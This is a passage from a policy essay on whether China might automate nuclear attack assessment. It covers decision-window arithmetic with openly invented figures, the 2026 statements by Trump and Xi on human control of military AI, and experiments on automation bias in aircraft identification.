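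The 2025 white paper repeats China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", as Cheng quotes it. The pledge gives China a strong reason to get its assessments right, because a launch on a false alarm would be a first use, whatever its leaders believed at the time. But neither the pledge nor the paper's commitment to improving strategic early warning specifies whether people or software should assess an attack.

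The November 2026 understanding is the least clear. Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major Military Actions* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions.

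Read literally, this goes further than the Lima affirmation in one respect, because "any military decisions" could include a program's decision to label an event as an attack. But "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who forwarded the program's output without checking it would still be involved. In the same interview, Bessent also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an article for *The Epoch Times*. That version would not cover assessment.

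The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump* (2026), which draws on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent described an agreement between the two leaders, but this report describes only what Xi urged, and its passage on AI does not mention military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both versions but quotes no joint text that would settle the difference.

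Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without explaining what they would require of either side, and the White House did not answer *The Epoch Times*'s request for more detail. Xi said that "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war", in remarks carried by Xinhua before a three-way meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). These remarks give PLA engineers no guidance on whether a fused assessment may go to the leadership without separate confirmation from satellite and radar.

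## How much of the decision window would pass from people to machines?

Xi Jinping's authority to refuse a launch would matter little if a warning reached him too late for him to question it. His decision window is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which an order can still take effect:

window = flight time − detection − assessment − sending the order − launching − getting clear of the blast

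The last item is there because a nearby nuclear explosion could destroy a missile that has only just left its silo.

Few of these values are public beyond the ICBM's half-hour flight and the three to four minutes that a satellite alert reportedly takes. There are only hints about how long the launch itself takes. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist quoted by Defence24, claimed that units had cut their reaction times "from days and hours to minutes", but gave no exact figure. Defence24 also describes a brigade, evidently in an exercise, that fired its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the enemy's warheads were due. But the brigade had just finished its preparations when the warning came, so its timing may make the force look faster than it is. The rapid ICBM launches of December 2024, and a similar test in September 2023 that the Arms Control Association mentions,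 show the interval between launches but do not establish how long the first launch takes after an order.

The table therefore uses invented figures for everything except the ICBM's flight time. All values are in minutes.

| | ICBM, staff assessment | ICBM, automated assessment | Submarine missile, staff assessment | Submarine missile, automated assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
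| Detection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Sending the order | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Launching | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Getting clear | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Left for leaders | 13 | 18 | −2 | 3 |

Against an ICBM, automation gives leaders 18 minutes, compared with 13 after a staff assessment. Some of that time would go to finding Xi, getting him to a secure line and briefing him. If that took five minutes, he would have 13 minutes to think with automation and eight without it.

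Against the submarine missile, the slower process fails because the warheads would land two minutes before China's missiles were safe. Automation creates a three-minute decision window, which might pass before anyone had reached Xi. An attacker could also fire both kinds of missile together, and the shorter flight time would then apply to whatever the submarines targeted.

### Waiting for radar

If China required radar to confirm the satellite warning, the decision window would shrink by far more than software could add. The radars would see an ICBM only for about the last nine and a half minutes of its flight. In the illustration, sending the order, launching and getting clear take nine of those minutes. That would leave about half a minute for the radar crew to establish a track and for leaders to decide.

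A radar further forward would give more warning, about 2.4 minutes for every 1,000 km between it and the silos along the missile's path. But the new silo fields are in northern and western China, and an ICBM from Montana would approach them over the Arctic and Siberia, so China has little territory in front of the silos for such a radar.

Assessing the satellite data faster would barely change this. The assessment would end at minute three instead of minute eight, but the radar would still detect nothing until after minute 20.

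While they waited for the radar result, leaders could decide what to do if it confirmed the attack. They would have 12 minutes to discuss this after a staff assessment, or 17 after an automated one, but they would have only satellite data to go on. There would be no time for discussion once the radar result arrived, so the person or program that declared the attack "confirmed" would in effect set off the launch.

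Missile crews could also use the wait to prepare for launch. If they completed three of the four minutes of preparations before the radar result arrived, leaders would then have three and a half minutes to decide instead of half a minute. This requires no AI, but leaders would have to raise the alert level on satellite evidence alone.

Radar could confirm a submarine missile much sooner. A 15-minute flight covers about 3,000 km, so the submarine would be in the western Pacific or closer. From 1,000 km away, a coastal radar facing the right way could detect a missile once it had climbed above about 80 km, roughly two minutes after launch. A second confirmation would then add almost no delay, but the flight is so short that there would still be hardly any time to decide.

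### The 90-second claim

The most widely quoted figure on AI and nuclear decisions is 90 seconds, which two Academy of Military Science researchers gave as the length of a future American decision. They credited the time saved to AI "and other technologies". La Nouvelle Tribune, Clubic and United Daily News (聯合新聞網) repeat the figure from the *New York Times* without naming the paper it came from or explaining how the researchers arrived at it.

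It is also unclear what their baseline of 15 to 30 minutes measures. It looks very much like a range of missile flight times, from a submarine-launched missile to an ICBM. If so, they compared the time an attack leaves for a decision with the time a decision takes, which can be much shorter, since a president with 30 minutes available might already decide in five.

Ninety seconds is too short for the whole response to an attack, because satellites need much of that time to detect a launch, before anyone has assessed it or briefed the president. It is also very short for the president's part alone. Reading 225 words aloud at 150 words a minute would take all 90 seconds and leave no time for questions.

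The figure is easier to believe for an attack that the United States starts, because there would be no incoming missile to detect. If American sensors found a Chinese launcher on the move, software could very quickly match it with a weapon and give commanders a strike plan. United Daily News links the scenario to Chinese worries about an American strategic advantage and, in an extreme case, a pre-emptive strike. But none of the accounts says that the two researchers had such an attack in mind.

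The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that U.S. Air Force and Space Force officials expect AI to speed up decision cycles and help orders get through quickly and securely. They also say that a machine alone will never be in a position to decide on nuclear use. Their statements support the direction of the Chinese claim but not the number.

A faster American decision would give China less time before the launch, for example to move a launcher that American sensors had just found. Once the missiles were in the air, Chinese leaders would have the same half hour of warning whether the president had taken 90 seconds or 30 minutes to order the attack.

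### Minutes, judgements and choices

Minutes are a poor measure of how much a machine has taken over. With a staff assessment, people spend 19 of the ICBM's 30 minutes weighing the evidence, six for the staff and 13 for the leaders. With an automated assessment, the software uses one minute and leaders have 18. People lose only one minute, even though software has replaced the staff's assessment.

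Software would now make the judgements that used to take the staff six minutes. It would conclude that the bright points are rockets, that two hundred tracks are two hundred separate missiles, and that the pattern fits a disarming strike. Leaders could accept or doubt those conclusions, but they could not repeat the work, whether they had 18 minutes or 50.

The Soviet Union built an extreme version of this arrangement during the Cold War. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that the semi-automatic "Dead Hand" system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If it found none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. The official still made the final decision, but he received that authority only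 because of automated assessments that the country was under nuclear attack and its leaders were dead. Dead Hand required a detected explosion, which is much stronger evidence of an attack than a prediction.

Software can also shape a decision by drawing up the options, as the 2021 *Journal of Intelligence* article predicted. China Brief calls this a "generative" role, but the article appeared a year before ChatGPT and may refer to older kinds of planning software. China Brief gives no example of such options, and nothing in its account suggests that the PLA has a system that produces them.

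The danger in such a list lies mostly in what the program counts. Suppose China has 100 loaded silos, about the number the Pentagon reports, and three missiles would survive an American strike, as in the CSIS model. A program that ranks options by the number of missiles left for retaliation, and takes the attack as given, would offer Xi this comparison:

launch now: 100 missiles; wait: 3 missiles

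Now suppose the program includes a 90 per cent chance that the alarm is false. If China waits, the average number of missiles it still has is:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.3

Launching at once would use all 100, with a 90 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Both calculations are correct on their own assumptions, but waiting looks absurd in the first and like the obvious choice in the second. A leader who saw only the first would still choose freely between the options he was given.

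Human planners also frame a leader's choices, and a list of options that leaves out waiting is misleading whoever writes it. But planners write war plans years in advance, so officers can debate and correct them in peacetime. If software composed the options during the attack, Xi would be the first person to see them. SIPRI (2025) warns that opaque recommendations from an AI decision-support system can bias a decision-maker towards acting. The silo example suggests one way that could happen, since the losses from waiting are easy to quantify but the chance of a false alarm is not.

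### Would faster assessment give leaders more time?

Some scholars whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite fear that automated systems will decide so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can step in. The more hopeful view is that faster warning gives leaders time to think, but this fits the time budget only if nobody uses the five minutes saved for something else.

Checking the program's work could take more time than the program saves. If officers repeated the full six-minute assessment, leaders would have 12 minutes to decide, one fewer than without the software. The warning centre could avoid the delay by alerting Xi at minute three and continuing to check while he was being briefed. He would then have to treat the first report as provisional, which would be hard after hearing that two hundred missiles were on their way.

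A warning centre might also use the time saved to keep watching. At minute three, the satellites might have detected only the first few launches of a large attack. By minute eight they would have a fuller count, and a glint of sunlight on cloud that looked like a launch might have faded. Leaders would get the same 13 minutes as before, with better evidence. I think that is the best use of the minutes, but China could not also use them to give leaders the extra time for thought that supporters of AI promise.

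The time saved could also be lost for reasons outside the warning centre. Defence24 points out that submarine-launched missiles, hypersonic missiles and missiles on unusually low trajectories drastically shorten the window, and that shorter-range American nuclear missiles in the Indo-Pacific would further strain the Chinese system. A flight five minutes shorter would cancel all the time the software had saved. SIPRI says that military AI with no nuclear role may also reduce the time for decisions in a crisis.

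A government might deliberately give up decision time. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, accompanied by different kinds of nuclear threat. Responses from all three groups provided some, though inconsistent, evidence that a threat was more believable or more effective when an automated system would carry it out. The study concerns aggressive threats, not retaliation after a warning, and China has shown no sign of wanting such a system. Still, the study suggests why a leader might see some advantage in having less time to change his mind.

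### How people respond to a machine's advice

The time left for people to decide will do little good if they use it to agree with the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and warns that it can lead people to favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it.

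The largest experiment on the subject in a security setting tested how people identify aircraft, not missiles. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including about 1,000 city-dwellers in China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten images of partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

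People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well when practising.

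These figures measure how much people relied on advice, including good advice, so they are not error rates. The participants also had little skill of their own. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where random guessing would average 2.5, and it is quite sensible for people who are only guessing to change their answers.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) address part of that problem. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which a person could check the AI's answer against the picture.

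| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimate is the most useful figure for a warning centre because it covers only the rounds in which the AI had made a mistake, and allows for differences in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about one time in twelve, and the public nearly one time in five. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference between cadets and the public, but they did not test this. The public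 had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. In a warning centre, that tendency could lead staff to dismiss a real attack. But the experiment could not distinguish distrust of the AI from ordinary confidence in one's first answer.

Officers in combat have both relied too heavily on automated systems and wrongly overridden them. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed. Those failures, and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings, helped cause three deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme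 stress.

A Chinese warning officer would probably find it harder to reject a wrong answer than the cadets did. The cadets could look at the wing and the tail, but an officer can't look at a missile over the Arctic. The experiment's AI was also wrong about half the time, while a warning program might be right every day for years. In earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

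On the other hand, an officer who could start a nuclear war might be more careful than a cadet who has a few seconds to decide and risks only a tiny course credit. A warning centre has several people on duty who can question each other. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on PLA officers, so the rate of one in twelve should not be applied to them. The study also did not test what happens when the software raises no alarm. An officer who assumes that no alarm means no attack could miss a real one.

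### What would be left to people

If China automated attack assessment for an early warning counterstrike, leaders would still judge whether the reported attack made political sense. A program might report two hundred missiles, but its assessment would not take into account that the American president had telephoned an hour earlier or that the two navies had been exchanging fire since morning. Leaders would also choose whether to launch, how much of the force to use, and whether to accept the loss of the silos and retaliate later with whatever survived.

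For the first 20 minutes of an ICBM attack, Chinese leaders would have little evidence beyond satellite detections that software had sorted, counted and summarised. Their main information from outside those programs would be intelligence about American forces and any contact with Washington. If China's satellites had missed the launches, leaders would have even less evidence.

After ordering a launch, China's leaders might still have to decide whether to cancel it. Defence24 argues that Xi matters most because only he could forbid a launch if an attack turned out to be accidental or limited, and that the greater danger is a planned response that nobody stops. In the illustration, the last useful launch order would leave Beijing at minute 21 and reach the crews at minute 24, and the missiles would launch at minute 28. A cancellation that also took three minutes to arrive could leave as late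 as minute 25. By then, the radars would have been able to detect any incoming ICBMs for about four and a half minutes.

Radar data might therefore arrive too late to authorise a launch but in time to stop one. This would guard against a satellite false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983, but only if the crews were listening for a cancellation, the links to them still worked, and someone in Beijing was willing to trust an empty radar screen over a program that reported an attack with high confidence. A broken radar or lost link would delay retaliation if China waited for radar before ordering a launch, but would allow the launch to go ahead if China launched unless someone cancelled the order.
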